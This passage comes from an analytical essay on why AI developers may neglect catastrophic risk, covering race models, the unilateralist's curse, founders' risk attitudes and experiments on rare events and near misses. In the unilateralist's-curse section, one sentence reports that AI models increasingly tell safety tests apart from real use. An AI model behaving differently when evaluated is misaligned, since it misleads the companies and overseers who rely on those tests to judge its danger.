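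A disaster that killed everyone would kill the founders too. In Jones's model, a founder's wealth is a strong reason for caution if gamma is 2, but a much weaker one if gamma is 1.

Fear of death restrains a founder only if holding back makes the founder safer. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous system, the founder may die either way.

### A race in which the catastrophe cancels out

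David Tan, a finance researcher, modeled this last point mathematically in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first circulated in December 2025 and revised in May 2026. In his model, two players race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do all human mental work. Tan mainly has the United States and China in mind, but applies the same reasoning to companies.

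The player who deploys first, the leader, pays a cost I. With probability π (pi) the AI is safe and has a value of V, of which the follower receives a share S and the leader the rest. With probability 1 − π it causes a catastrophe that costs each player D. Their average payoffs are:

- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected cost of the catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it drops out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V is greater than I/((1 − 2S)π).

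Suppose the AI is worth $1 trillion, deployment costs $100 billion and the winner takes everything. There is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that costs each player $20 trillion. On average, the leader then loses $1.2 trillion and the follower loses $2 trillion, so leading is better by $800 billion. If the catastrophe would cost each player $40 trillion instead, the average losses rise to $3.2 trillion and $4 trillion, but leading is still better by $800 billion.

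Tan's "suicide region" is the range of values for the AI in which players deploy first even though they expect to lose by doing so. In the example, it runs from $111 billion to $2.3 trillion. A planner who counted both players' losses would wait until the AI was worth $4.6 trillion. The players deploy too early even though they know the odds and would suffer from the catastrophe themselves.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that does not strike first preserves the peace, at least for a while. The more destructive a war would be, the stronger its reason to wait. In the AI race, waiting does not avoid the danger, because the other player deploys.

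### How far the cancellation depends on its assumptions

Tan assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, but the race would continue even if the follower got a substantial share. In the example, leading remains better until the follower's share reaches 44%. Today's AI market does not appear to have only one winner. Investors value both Anthropic and OpenAI at more than $1 trillion, so they evidently don't expect either to end up with nothing. But Tan's assumption concerns a future AI that would let its owner dominate everyone else, and today's valuations can't show whether such an AI will exist.

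The assumption that the risk is the same whoever leads matters more. If a player in the example thinks its rival's AI is more than four percentage points safer than its own, it should let the rival win. If it thinks its own AI is safer, it has an extra reason to hurry, which Tan calls the saviour premium and which equals D multiplied by the difference in safety. If the player puts its own AI's chance of being safe at 90% and its rival's at 85%, the premium is $1 trillion, and the player should deploy first even if the AI is worth nothing. A worse catastrophe then speeds up the race, although if both players believe they are the safer one, at least one of them is wrong.

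Tan also compares leading and following at the same moment. If the rival isn't ready yet, waiting allows more time for safety research, and the better choice again depends on the size of the catastrophe. Suppose the rival would deploy a year later, when the risk has fallen from 10% to 8%. Leading would still be better if the catastrophe cost each player $20 trillion, but waiting would be better if it cost more than $40 trillion.

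Tan doubts that a limited AI disaster would slow the race, because fear of a larger one affects the leader and the follower equally. This argument is less convincing for companies, because a limited disaster would probably bring lawsuits and lost customers to the company that caused it. If that company were the leader, the follower would not bear the same costs, so the effects would not cancel out.

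Tan's proposed remedies change the payoffs. Because nobody could collect damages after an extinction, the leader could deposit money before deployment and lose it for deploying without an independent safety certificate. Tan calculates that the deposit would have to be twice D, or $40 trillion in the example, and accepts that nobody could pay this. But in that calculation, the leader loses the deposit only if the AI goes wrong. If the leader always lost it for deploying without a certificate, $800 billion would be enough to remove the advantage of going first.

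The other remedy is for the players to agree in advance to share the prize. In the example, the leader would wait as long as the planner would only if the follower received 49% of the prize. Tan adds that players who could monitor each other might relax while both were far from AGI, but that as one came close, the other might rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing.

### When restraint is stable

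In Tan's model somebody always deploys, so a follower faces a catastrophe. If neither player in the example deployed, both would avoid an expected loss of more than $1 trillion. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, includes this possibility.

In the model, two countries each choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and accelerating by doing less to reduce the risks. The country that develops AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

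Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 20%. The table shows one country's average payoff.

| Shared cost | This country's choice | If the rival is cautious | If the rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Be cautious | 60 | 26 |
| 10 | Accelerate | 74 | 50 |
| 40 | Be cautious | 60 | −4 |
| 40 | Accelerate | 44 | 20 |

When the shared cost is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. Both accelerate and receive 50, although each would have received 60 if both had been cautious. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. When the cost is 40, a country that expects its rival to be cautious does better by being cautious too. Mutual caution is stable once the cost exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 24 in this example.

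Tan's cancellation still appears in the last column. If a rival accelerates, accelerating is better by 24 points whatever the shared cost. The best response to a racing rival is therefore the same in the models, but they differ on whether each player can expect the other to hold back. Tan argues that in the present race it's too late for that. Abraham and colleagues stress that countries would need ways to verify each other's restraint.

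Abraham and colleagues also extend their model to many rounds, in which countries repeatedly choose between caution and acceleration and earn money from ordinary AI products until AGI arrives. If caution is more profitable in the meantime, perhaps because customers prefer reliable products, the extra income can outweigh the temptation to accelerate. Restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer, because caution then needs a larger advantage in income. With a shared cost of 10, caution has to earn about 1.6 points more per round than acceleration if the chance of AGI in each round is 10%, and 14 points more if the chance is 50%.

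In the model, companies do what their governments want, so it offers little evidence on whether companies could agree on restraint by themselves. They would have to check on one another, and competition law limits what rivals may agree to. The model also includes no shared harm from AGI that cautious countries develop. If careful development could cause a catastrophe too, mutual restraint would be worth less.

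Katzke and Futerman (2024) are more hopeful about cooperation between states. They describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint if it can trust the other. People who favour racing assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that, under the same assumptions, a race could lead to war between great powers or to the loss of control over AI. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) extends a race model to include dangers that accumulate over time and concludes that these dangers could create conditions for cooperation.

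Racing can also lead developers to neglect a disaster that would hurt only themselves. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, simulated developers who tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. Those who skip safety work move faster but may lose all their gains in a disaster, while careful developers lose nothing. If skipping safety work makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, developers in a short race do better as a group with safety work once the risk of disaster exceeds 33%. But when every developer competes with all the others, they tend to end up skipping it until the risk reaches 78%.

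Unsafe work spread less in simulations where a few developers had many competitors and most had only a few. In a long race, where everyday products matter more than the final prize, developers could be more careful than was good for the group when the level of risk was low.

### The winner's curse and the unilateralist's curse

The race models mostly assume that every player has the same correct estimate of the danger. In reality, estimates differ, and a company with an unusually low estimate is more likely to go ahead.

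Auctions produce a similar effect, known as the winner's curse. Suppose five investors bid for a startup that is worth $10 billion. Their estimates are right on average, but typically miss by about $2 billion in either direction. The highest of the five will average about $12.3 billion, so if each investor bids their own estimate, the winner will usually overpay. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, notes that everyone else at the auction thought the item was worth less than the winner did. A sensible bidder therefore offers less than their own estimate. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* counts the winner's curse among the problems of an AI industry with many venture-backed startups.

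*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) applies the same reasoning to people who want to do good. Each of several actors can take some step alone, and does so if they judge that it would benefit everyone. If each actor independently has a probability p of wrongly approving a harmful step, the probability that at least one of N actors does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

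Suppose companies make independent judgments of a release that vary around the truth in a bell curve, and the release is harmful by one standard deviation, the typical spread of those judgments. A single company would wrongly approve it 16% of the time. At least one of five companies would approve it 58% of the time, and at least one of ten 82% of the time. Even though no company is selfish or biased, one that approves the release gives the danger too little weight because its error happened to be large and optimistic.

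Bostrom and colleagues cite the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia as a historical example. Many people could have released rabbits there, but in 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin had a dozen or two brought from England, expecting them to do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The 58% figure assumes that the companies' errors are independent. AI companies hire from the same pool of researchers and read much of the same research, so their errors probably overlap. If all five made exactly the same error, the probability would fall to 16%, but a company could then take no reassurance from the others agreeing with it. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly distinguish safety tests from real use, which could mislead every company in the same direction. The figure also assumes that one release is enough to do the damage, so the problem is less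 severe if a company can withdraw a harmful model in time.

Companies could compensate by demanding stronger evidence of benefit before they act. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if helpful and harmful steps are equally common, four actors should each require an estimated benefit of one standard deviation. If five companies used this threshold, the chance that at least one approved the harmful release would fall from 58% to 11%, while the chance that at least one approved an equally beneficial release would be 97%. A majority vote among the five would approve the harmful release 3% of the time and the beneficial one 97%.

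Giving every company a veto would go too far, because the most pessimistic one would decide for all of them. Bostrom and colleagues describe the same problem in the United Nations Security Council, where any of five countries can block a resolution that the others think would benefit everyone.

In a commercial race, a company that raises its threshold alone may lose customers to rivals that don't. It may also believe that its own release would be safer than theirs. The saviour premium has a different cause from the unilateralist's curse, though Tan treats it as a form of the curse. The premium arises only because a player thinks its own AI is safer, whereas Bostrom and colleagues, in their account of the curse, assume that a step has the same value whoever takes it. Pooling estimates of how dangerous AI is would reduce the curse, but it would remove the premium only if the companies also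 agreed about whose AI was safest.

### Customers who pay for safety

Competition can also lead companies to spend more on safety. In Tsoy's October 2026 economic model, a supplier sells a language model to competing businesses, whose reputations suffer when it causes accidents. A travel agency's reputation, for example, would suffer if its chatbot gave bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. The businesses are therefore willing to pay more for a safer language model, which gives the supplier a reason to make one even though it bears no direct cost from the accidents.

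One improvement by the supplier makes the product safer for every agency, so the reward for safety work grows with the number of customers. The supplier may do so much that the agencies don't need to add any safety training of their own. If it does too little, that is because it bargains over its fee with each agency separately. All of them could gain if the agencies jointly paid for more safety work, but separate bargaining doesn't lead to that. In the model, a legal minimum standard never reduces total spending on safety, although a very strict one could drive the supplier out of the market.

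Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and covers only smaller errors that become predictably less frequent as developers add training data. The agencies pay for safety because these errors hurt their own business. They have much less reason to pay a supplier to prevent a disaster whose victims are mostly strangers, especially if they can't tell which supplier is less likely to cause one.

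## Surveys and tests of founders' willingness to take risks

Limited liability and competition give a company the same incentives whoever runs it, but AI companies may also underweight catastrophe because the people running them are more willing to take risks than most. Founders have to choose to start a company, persuade investors to fund it, and keep it running while most of its competitors disappear. Each step could favour people who tolerate risk, even if nobody intends that.

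### Founding, funding and survival

Kerr, Kerr and Xu (2017), in *Personality Traits of Entrepreneurs*, a review of research since 2000, cite estimates that more than half of startups close within six years and that 75% of entrepreneurs leave with no equity. People who dislike risk therefore have good reason to stay in a job, and those who tolerate it are somewhat more likely to leave. In an American study by Ahn (2010), people whose risk tolerance was one standard deviation above average were 13% more likely than otherwise identical people to become self-employed. Hvide and Panos (2014) followed 400,000 Norwegian men and found that those who owned shares, a sign that they accepted financial risk, were about 50% more likely to start a firm.

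Venture investors have a reason to prefer bold founders, whatever their own temperament. Suppose a fund puts $1 million into each of 100 companies. If the founders are cautious, each company reliably returns $2 million and the fund doubles its money. If they are bold, each company has a 2% chance of returning $150 million and otherwise returns nothing. The fund then gets back $300 million on average, and the chance that all 100 companies fail is only 13%. But each bold founder has just one company and a 98% chance of getting nothing. The fund can bear that risk much more easily than the founders can, so it needs founders who are willing to take it.

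The calculation depends on the companies failing independently. If one event could ruin all 100 at once, spreading the money would not protect the fund. An AI catastrophe might be such an event, but limited liability would still cap the fund's loss at the $100 million it invested.

There is less evidence on whom investors pick. Kerr, Kerr and Dalton (2019), in *Risk attitudes and personality traits of entrepreneurs and venture team members*, saw signs of greater risk tolerance among leaders whose companies had raised more than $250,000 in venture funding. They advised caution, partly because their sample excluded companies that had already failed. Hall and Woodward (2010) used the actual payoffs of venture-backed companies to work out how much risk a founder would need to tolerate for founding one to be worthwhile. Someone with a coefficient of relative risk aversion (gamma) of 2 and about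 $189,000 in assets would be indifferent between founding such a company and working for a salary. A person with more savings could sensibly found one without being unusually risk-tolerant.

Survival could have the largest effect of all. Suppose 1,000 bold founders each have a 2% chance of building a giant company, and 1,000 cautious founders each have a 0.2% chance. On average, the bold group produces 20 giants and the cautious group produces two, so bold founders lead 91% of the giants despite being half of those who started. If just one founder in ten were bold, bold founders would still lead slightly more than half of the giants. A survey could therefore find that founders in general are quite cautious even if most heads of the very largest companies are bold. Because their risks turned out well, these leaders might also mistake luck for judgment.

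The example assumes that boldness makes a giant company ten times as likely. Nobody has measured that ratio, and research on ordinary companies gives little reason to expect such a large effect. According to the 2017 review by Kerr and colleagues, a meta-analysis of 60 studies linked risk-taking to plans to found a company, but not to the company's later growth, profit or survival. The firms started by Norwegian share owners had about 25% lower sales than other new firms. Hvide and Panos had predicted this because they expected cautious people to start a company only if they had a very good idea. In Germany, self-employed people with a moderate attitude to risk gave up self-employment at a rate 40% below that of both the cautious and the bold.

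Companies with cautious founders might therefore be more likely to survive. But these studies measured typical companies, and giant companies are very rare. Taking risks could reduce an average company's sales and still raise the chance of extreme success.

### Founders compared with managers and employees

Researchers have tried to measure founders' attitudes to risk for decades, with conflicting results. In *Risk Taking Propensity of Entrepreneurs* (1980), Brockhaus gave 31 new founders and 62 managers a questionnaire about hypothetical dilemmas and found no clear difference. In 2001 Stewart and Roth combined the results of earlier studies and concluded that entrepreneurs, especially those who wanted their companies to grow, were more inclined to take risks than managers.

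*Risk propensity differences between managers and entrepreneurs* (Miner and Raju, 2004) disputed this with data from 14 other studies, in which entrepreneurs appeared more cautious than managers. Those studies used projective tests, in which people respond to open-ended material and a researcher infers their attitudes from the answers. *Data quality affects meta-analytic conclusions* (Stewart and Roth, 2004) replied that the additional studies had methodological problems. The dispute was partly about which kind of test to trust, and later work confirms that the choice of test matters a great deal.

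Kerr and colleagues' 2019 survey measured the risk tolerance of 999 people at CIC, a company that rents offices in Boston, Cambridge and St. Louis to startups and outposts of large firms. Participants rated how much they enjoyed taking risks, both in general and with money. As a reward for taking part, they chose either a $5 gift card or entry into a lottery for a $2,000 one. Depending on the measure, founders were 22% to 41% more risk-tolerant than ordinary employees, while chief executives and other leaders who had not founded their companies were 13% to 24% more so.

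The gap between founders and these other leaders was smallest for the lottery, so founders may exaggerate their boldness when they describe themselves. A clear majority chose a ticket worth $2 on average over the $5 card, but this is a weak test of caution, because people who give up $3 for excitement may still be very careful with their savings.

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Entrepreneurship*, Koudstaal, Sloof and van Praag (2014) measured risk aversion and loss aversion separately in an experiment with 910 entrepreneurs, 397 managers and 981 employees in the Netherlands. In one test, participants chose between an even chance of winning €300 and various guaranteed sums. In another, they could accept or refuse bets with an even chance of winning €6 or losing an amount between €1 and €10. The researchers paid a few randomly chosen participants according to their decisions.

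| | Entrepreneurs | Managers | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain sum judged as good as an even chance of €300 | €125–150 | €125–150 | €100–125 |
| Weight of a loss relative to an equal gain | 1.11 | 1.18 | 1.23 |
| Approximate loss they would risk for an even chance of €6 | €5.40 | €5.10 | €4.90 |

Entrepreneurs described themselves as more willing to take risks than managers did, but the two groups valued the €300 gamble about equally. Entrepreneurs differed from managers only in being slightly less loss-averse, and would risk about 30 cents more for the same possible gain. The results were similar among more successful entrepreneurs, which matters because 43% of the entrepreneurs studied had at most one employee.

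A third test is closer to the situation in AI, where nobody knows the odds. Participants could bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls, or from one with an unknown mixture, where the prize was usually larger. Entrepreneurs were no more willing to bet on the unknown mixture than managers and employees with similar backgrounds.

Holm, Opper and Nee (2013), in *Entrepreneurs Under Uncertainty*, tested 700 chief executives of private manufacturing firms around Shanghai, most of them founders, and 200 other local people of similar age and sex. They also found no difference between the groups in attitudes to unknown odds. When the odds were known, the chief executives were slightly more cautious than the others, but the difference was not reliable. The stakes were fairly serious, since the average participant earned about half of a typical chief executive's daily income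 in 25 minutes.

The chief executives were, however, more willing to compete against several other people and to let a stranger decide how much money they received. Both groups expected slightly less than half of their competitors to beat them, so a higher opinion of themselves does not explain the chief executives' greater interest in competing. Holm and colleagues conclude that the chief executives liked competition more. People who like competition might join a race to build AI without being unusually tolerant of its dangers.

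Xu and Ruef (2004), in *The Myth of the Risk-Tolerant Entrepreneur*, found that Americans who were starting businesses were more cautious with money than those who weren't. They suggest that founders accept the risks of business because they value independence. However, their sample was representative of American founders in general, few of whom are trying to build a giant technology company.

Across the tests, founders differ more clearly from employees than from managers in their willingness to take risks. A board that replaced a founder with a professional manager might therefore get someone with much the same attitude to risk.

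It is also unclear whether bold people become founders or founding makes people bolder. Holm and colleagues found that chief executives with more than 15 years in business behaved much like those with less than five, which is some evidence that experience doesn't gradually change how they behave. But all the executives' firms had survived for at least three years, and the researchers acknowledge that reckless owners may already have gone out of business.

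### Rare losses that look safe

Of these studies, *Missing the boat or sinking the boat* (Mullins and Forlani, 2005) came closest to testing the heads of very successful companies. Its participants were 75 chief executives of the fastest-growing public companies in the United States, who had founded an average of 3.4 firms. Each read descriptions of four imaginary ventures and chose one. All four had the same average return, and each was as likely to beat its target as to miss it.

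| Chance of missing the target | Size of the shortfall | Standard deviation of outcomes | Average risk rating (1–7) | Number who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 million | $2.2 million | 2.0 | 25 |
| 10% | $25 million | $11.2 million | 3.2 | 37 |
| 30% | $5 million | $3.9 million | 4.6 | 3 |
| 30% | $25 million | $19.4 million | 5.6 | 10 |

Mullins and Forlani call the chief executives surprisingly risk-averse because 83% of them chose a venture with only a 10% chance of a shortfall. But about half of the chief executives chose a 10% chance of missing the target by $25 million. On average, the group rated that venture as less risky than one with a 30% chance of missing by $5 million, although the standard deviation of its outcomes, calculated from the stated odds, was almost three times as large. This suggests that the chief executives avoided likely losses, but that a rare and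 much larger loss did not deter most of them.

The study's results also suggest a cause. Among chief executives who chose a 10% chance of a shortfall, those who picked the $25 million venture had no greater general taste for gambling than those who picked the $5 million one, but they saw less risk in the ventures as a whole. Taste for gambling mattered only in the choice between a 10% and a 30% chance of a large shortfall.

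If the same pattern held for catastrophes, the main problem would be a low estimate of the danger, not a high tolerance for it. That is a large extrapolation from hypothetical choices made by 75 of the 540 people invited. Many of these companies could also have survived a $25 million shortfall.

Busenitz (1999), in *Entrepreneurial Risk and Strategic Decision Making*, proposed a similar explanation for founders in general. Founders might rely more than other people on mental shortcuts that make a decision look less risky. If so, they could take big risks without particularly liking risk.

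### Overconfidence

Overconfidence means rating one's own knowledge, skill or prospects higher than the facts warrant. It can lead to the same decisions as a taste for risk, but it does so by distorting the founder's estimate of the odds. Suppose a venture costs $1 million and pays back $4 million if it succeeds. If the true chance of success is 20%, the venture returns only $800,000 on average, so even a founder who cared only about the average return would turn it down. A founder who believed the chance was 60% would expect to get back $2.4 million, and would invest even if they were more cautious, with a gamma of 1 and $2 million in savings.

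Founders tend to be optimistic. Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988) asked nearly 3,000 new business owners in the United States about their prospects, and 81% gave themselves at least a 70% chance of success. A third said they were certain to succeed. The owners were less optimistic about other businesses like their own. Some may have had good reasons for confidence, but so many new companies fail that the group was probably too optimistic.

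Camerer and Lovallo (1999) reproduced part of this behaviour in the laboratory. Students decided whether to enter a market that had room for only a few of them. The highest-ranked entrants shared $50 and the rest lost $10. More students entered when their rank depended on their skill at puzzles or trivia than when the experimenters assigned it at random. The effect was strongest among students who had volunteered knowing that skill would matter. They seem to have forgotten that their competitors had volunteered for the same reason. The founders of an AI company could make a similar mistake if they counted on being unusually talented or careful when their competitors think the same of themselves.

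Not every test finds this bias. The Chinese chief executives, for example, had modest expectations. It is also hard to distinguish overconfidence from risk tolerance in a survey, because founders who say they are comfortable with risk may just not expect to fail. In their 2017 review, Kerr and colleagues doubt that existing measures can fully separate the two.

Markets may partly correct extreme optimism. Hmieleski and Baron (2008) studied founders in fast-changing industries who strongly believed in their own abilities. Their companies did better when the founders were moderately rather than highly optimistic. But markets can correct a founder only about things that happen often enough to affect results, such as missed sales targets, so a company that underestimates the risk of a rare disaster can do very well until the disaster happens.

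### From business founders to the heads of AI companies

None of these studies tested the leaders of frontier AI companies, and even a reliable difference between groups would be weak evidence about so few people. In Holm and colleagues' experiment, chief executives were more trusting than other people by 19% of a standard deviation, so a randomly chosen chief executive would be more trusting than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group only about 55% of the time.

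The tests also mostly involved people's own money, often in small amounts. Mullins and Forlani came closer to testing how people treat risks to others. They told 19 of the chief executives in their study that they would be using their own money for a venture, and another 19 that they would be using investors' money. Six of the 19 with investors' money chose a venture with a 30% chance of a shortfall, compared with one of the 19 with their own. The source of the money had no clear effect on how large a loss they would risk.

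The numbers are small enough that chance could explain the difference. If the source of the money made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur about 9% of the time, according to an exact test. Investors also agree to take a risk and share the profits, whereas most victims of an AI catastrophe would have done neither. A founder who gambles freely with investors' money might be much more careful with other people's lives, but nobody has tested this.

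In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout nevertheless expects AI founders to underestimate catastrophic risk. He argues that technology founders are famously overconfident, optimistic and tolerant of risk, partly because venture capital rewards extremely fast growth. He also expects young companies to rely more on intuition than on careful risk management. To support his description of founders, Trout cites two reviews of research on entrepreneurs in general. Kerr, Kerr and Xu, who wrote one of them, found no consensus on how founders' attitudes to risk differ from other people's, and deliberately said little about overconfidence.

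Trout's argument about experience is more convincing, because it doesn't depend on founders having unusual personalities. Companies can quickly learn to judge risks that occur often, but they get no practice at judging rare catastrophes, so experience can't protect them from the winner's curse.

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic who said they went into AI out of fear may still be overconfident about their own companies. The business owners Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg surveyed were more hopeful about their own companies than about similar ones, and a founder who considers AI dangerous but trusts their own company to handle it has the same pattern of beliefs. That pattern doesn't prove overconfidence, because the founder's company may really be safer.

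People who want more AI safety organisations worry that the selection of founders works against them. Those who take catastrophic risk most seriously are often sceptical, cautious and interested in theory, and these traits don't help much with raising venture capital or launching a product quickly. One proposed remedy is to attract more people with a typical founder's temperament.

Critics of that idea think founders of AI safety organisations should be risk-averse, because a badly run safety organisation might do as much harm as a good one does good, whereas a venture fund can lose only the money it invests. Supporters of bolder founders reply that most such organisations could not make things much worse, given how much effort already goes into making AI more powerful. They make an exception for anyone who starts a new frontier AI company, so their argument does not cover companies like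 OpenAI and Anthropic.

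## Laboratory experiments on rare disasters and competitive races

The chief executives whom Mullins and Forlani tested thought a rare, large loss to be safer than a more frequent, small one. Experiments on ordinary people suggest that founders are not unusual in this. Many people give too little weight to rare losses, though others give them too much, and the weight they give depends heavily on whether they have read about the danger or learned about it by trial and error.

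### Described and experienced risks

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students at the Technion in Haifa a series of choices between two options. One choice was between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, with each point worth two cents. Half the students read these odds on a screen. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could try each as often as they liked, at no cost, before choosing one for real money. Among the students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who tried the buttons.

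In all six problems, students who read the odds seemed to give the rare outcome more weight than students who learned from trials did. Only 25 students per group faced each problem, and in one problem the difference could have been due to chance.

Part of the explanation is that rare events often don't occur in a short run of trials. The students typically pressed the buttons 15 times before choosing, and 78% saw the rare outcome less often than its true odds implied. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each time a company releases an AI model. The chance of 50 releases without a disaster is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. If many companies each made 50 releases, those with no disasters might conclude that the risk was close to zero. The rest would have seen at least one disaster in 50 releases and would estimate the risk at 2% or more. The companies' estimates would be right on average,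 but most companies would be too confident. If five companies shared their records, they would have 250 releases to learn from, and the chance that none had led to a disaster would be only 8%.

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined data from more than 6,000 people who made over 70,000 such choices. On average, the way people learned the odds changed their choices by 9.7 percentage points in the expected direction. When one option was safe and the other risky, the gap was about 20 points, and it grew as the outcome became rarer. When both options were risky, it almost disappeared on the same measure.

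An AI company that regards holding back as safe faces a choice like the first kind, so its experience of harmless releases could mislead it badly. If it instead expects a rival to release an equally dangerous model, it sees risk in both options, and the experiments give much less reason to expect an error.

Researchers disagree about how much of the gap comes from unlucky samples. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that such samples explain only part of it, while critics attribute it to people seeing rare events too seldom. Wulff and colleagues found that in 36% of cases participants had never seen one of the possible outcomes, which makes small samples the largest cause. But a gap remained even when people had seen the outcomes about as often as the true odds implied. A fuller record of accidents would lead executives to judge the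 risk correctly if small samples were the whole explanation, but it would help less if people also discount what they have seen.

Hertwig and colleagues illustrate the gap with vaccination. A parent who looks up a childhood vaccine may read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure afterwards. A doctor knows the same figure but has also vaccinated many children, nearly always without trouble, and may worry less. People inside AI companies have watched many releases pass without catastrophe, so they may also worry less than the public, even if both would quote the same odds. The comparison doesn't show which group is right, because the parent may be giving the seizure too much weight.

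In the experiments, the odds behind a button never changed. A company's next model is usually more capable than its last, so 50 harmless releases are weaker evidence about the next one than 50 presses are about a button. Experience is no guide at all to the risk of extinction, because anyone able to look back has survived. Olschewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Future of Decisions From Experience*, also note that most of this research uses simplified choices between two options with numerical outcomes. Deciding whether to release a model is very different.

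### Very small probabilities

Some people treat a small probability as zero, rather than just giving it too little weight. In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) asked people to bid for insurance against a real loss of $4. For most probabilities of loss, the average bid was close to the expected loss. At a probability of 1%, where the expected loss was four cents, some people bid nothing and others bid far more. A second experiment raised the loss to $40, and a similar split lasted through 50 rounds.

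An average would hide this split. If potential AI founders were split the same way, most of those who went ahead would be people who dismissed the danger, and the industry could give too little weight to catastrophe even if people as a whole did not.

In laboratory studies from the 1970s, Slovic and colleagues (1977), in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses*, found that people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. One of their two explanations was that people refuse to protect themselves against anything below some threshold of probability. Later studies found a somewhat smaller effect, according to Theil, in *To Insure or not to Insure?*

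Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, explain such a threshold without assuming that people are making a mistake. Finding out the true probability of a rare event takes time and effort, and for many small risks it isn't worth the trouble. This is a better excuse for a householder than for an AI company, which has the money to investigate a danger that its own leaders consider serious. But the investigation may not establish the probability, because there is no record of AI catastrophes to study.

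*Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (2012) reports an experiment with large sums of money that came closer to that situation, because some participants received only vague information about the odds. Whether the odds were exact or vague, many people would pay nothing for insurance, while many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the odds were vague, fewer people refused to pay anything, and the others offered more. If AI executives reacted the same way, not knowing the odds would make them more cautious.

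Raising the vague probability of a loss a thousandfold had almost no effect on what people would pay for insurance. The amount depended far more on how much they worried than on how likely they thought the loss was. An executive who sharply raised their estimate of the risk of catastrophe might likewise change little about the company's plans, though this is a guess, since buying insurance is a very different kind of decision.

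People also have trouble telling one small probability from another. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) told people the probability of a serious accident at a chemical plant and compared it with the probabilities of more familiar dangers, such as death in a car accident. They concluded that people could judge differences between low probabilities only when given fairly rich context of this kind. For AI catastrophe, there is no obviously comparable accident to use as context.

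Dread can instead lead people to give a small risk too much weight. Zeckhauser and Sunstein argue that people who fixate on a dreadful outcome may pay almost as much to remove a small risk of it as to remove one 20 times larger, and so take excessive precautions. They expect companies and governments to make the same mistake. A critic who finds any risk of extinction unacceptable could be making this mistake too, although the 10% to 25% odds that heads of AI companies have mentioned are not small.

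Those odds are also far above any probability that people in these experiments treated as zero. Threshold neglect therefore fits executives who privately consider the danger remote better than those who describe it as serious. It could still affect the second group if they judged each release separately, which Häggström warns against, and treated each small risk as zero.

Whole industries have dismissed a rare disaster before it happened. *High Stakes Decision Making* (2012) reports that before the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, chemical companies put the chance of such an accident so low that they ignored it. It traces this kind of neglect to the belief that a disaster will "not happen to me".

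### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have become a disaster but did not. People often take near misses as proof that the system works, when they could instead learn from them how a disaster might happen, without suffering the full damage of one. Learning this way should make up for some of the shortage of experience with disasters.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a fictional project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, but differently after the failure, even though only luck separated the near miss from the failure. NASA staff had particular reason to know better, since the agency had lost two Space Shuttles after earlier flights survived similar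 faults.

In further experiments by Dillon and Tinsley, people who knew about a near miss chose riskier options than people who didn't. They felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. The results suggest that people weren't simply responding sensibly to new evidence, although a system that survives a dangerous moment may really be more robust than people thought.

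If the same happens in AI companies, asking executives for their odds of catastrophe would not reveal it. An executive could keep quoting 20% in interviews while each incident that ended harmlessly made the danger feel less pressing. The executive would then give that estimate less and less weight in decisions without ever lowering it. Nobody has measured this in AI executives, and outsiders would find it hard to distinguish from a high tolerance for risk.

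The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people underestimated later danger and took fewer precautions when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, writes that a narrow escape can also make people more likely to prepare, depending on what kind of escape it was. She cites a study of evacuations in South Carolina in 1996, when Hurricane Bertha missed the state and Hurricane Fran threatened it soon afterwards. The researchers found no sign that the first, unnecessary alarm made people ignore the second. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, written for workplace safety specialists, therefore goes too far in calling the research "unequivocal" that people are much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming.

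Leaders can also influence how people interpret near misses. A study of NASA's records of problems on unmanned flights from 1989 to 2010 found that the agency recognised near misses when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the projects, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*. An AI company could therefore learn from its near misses, but its leaders would have to treat a harmless outcome as a warning while telling customers and investors that the product is safe.

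### A race between two imaginary companies

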